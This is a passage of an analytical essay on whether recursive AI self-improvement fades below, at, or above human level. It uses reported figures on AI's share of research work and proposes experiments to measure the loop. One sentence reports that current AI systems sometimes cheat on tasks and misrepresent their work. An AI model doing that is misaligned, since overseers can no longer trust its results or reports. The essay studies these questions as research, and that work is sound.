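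Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development. The two findings are consistent, because if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, development would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace this way. If it did 90 per cent, development would be ten times as fast, so a steady rise in AI's share could have little effect for a long time and then a very large one.

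There is less evidence about whole research projects. Chan and colleagues report that one automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Today's systems also sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work or need people to step in. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Debugging is a different skill from the ones Ord has in mind, such as noticing which conceptual problems matter, so these failures are weak evidence for or against his doubt.

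AI may be getting better at choosing the next step in a research project. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of its own researchers, and says that its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. These figures are also self-reported, and picking a good next step is easier than picking a good problem. If outsiders confirmed them, however, they would weaken the case that research judgement will keep self-improving AI near human level.

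### What would show where the loop fades

Fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop is strong, because companies are also hiring people and buying computers. The clearest sign would be an acceleration in algorithmic progress that the added staff and computers don't explain. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles about every 7.6 months. If that doubling time fell to four or five months and kept shrinking without faster growth in staff or computers, the loop would be the likely cause. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* warns that the loop could become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, so a steady pace is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened.

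If the self-improvement loop fades before AI reaches human level, AI should do a growing share of the research while the pace of progress barely changes, and people will probably still have to choose the problems or rescue failed projects. Further gains would then depend mainly on human researchers and new computers.

If self-improvement faded at human level, AI systems would complete entire projects that experts accepted, without human help, but each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last, and the systems would not get better at research than the best people. Full automation removes the limits that come from human researchers' time, so this pattern would need another explanation, such as a lack of anyone able to judge better research.

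If the loop fades above human level, doublings should get shorter at first and lengthen only after AI has clearly outperformed the best researchers.

Companies could learn much of this before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. A cheaper version would use AI researchers instead of human ones. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both. If doubling the researchers alone made little difference, millions of artificial ones would probably speed up progress much less than their number suggests.
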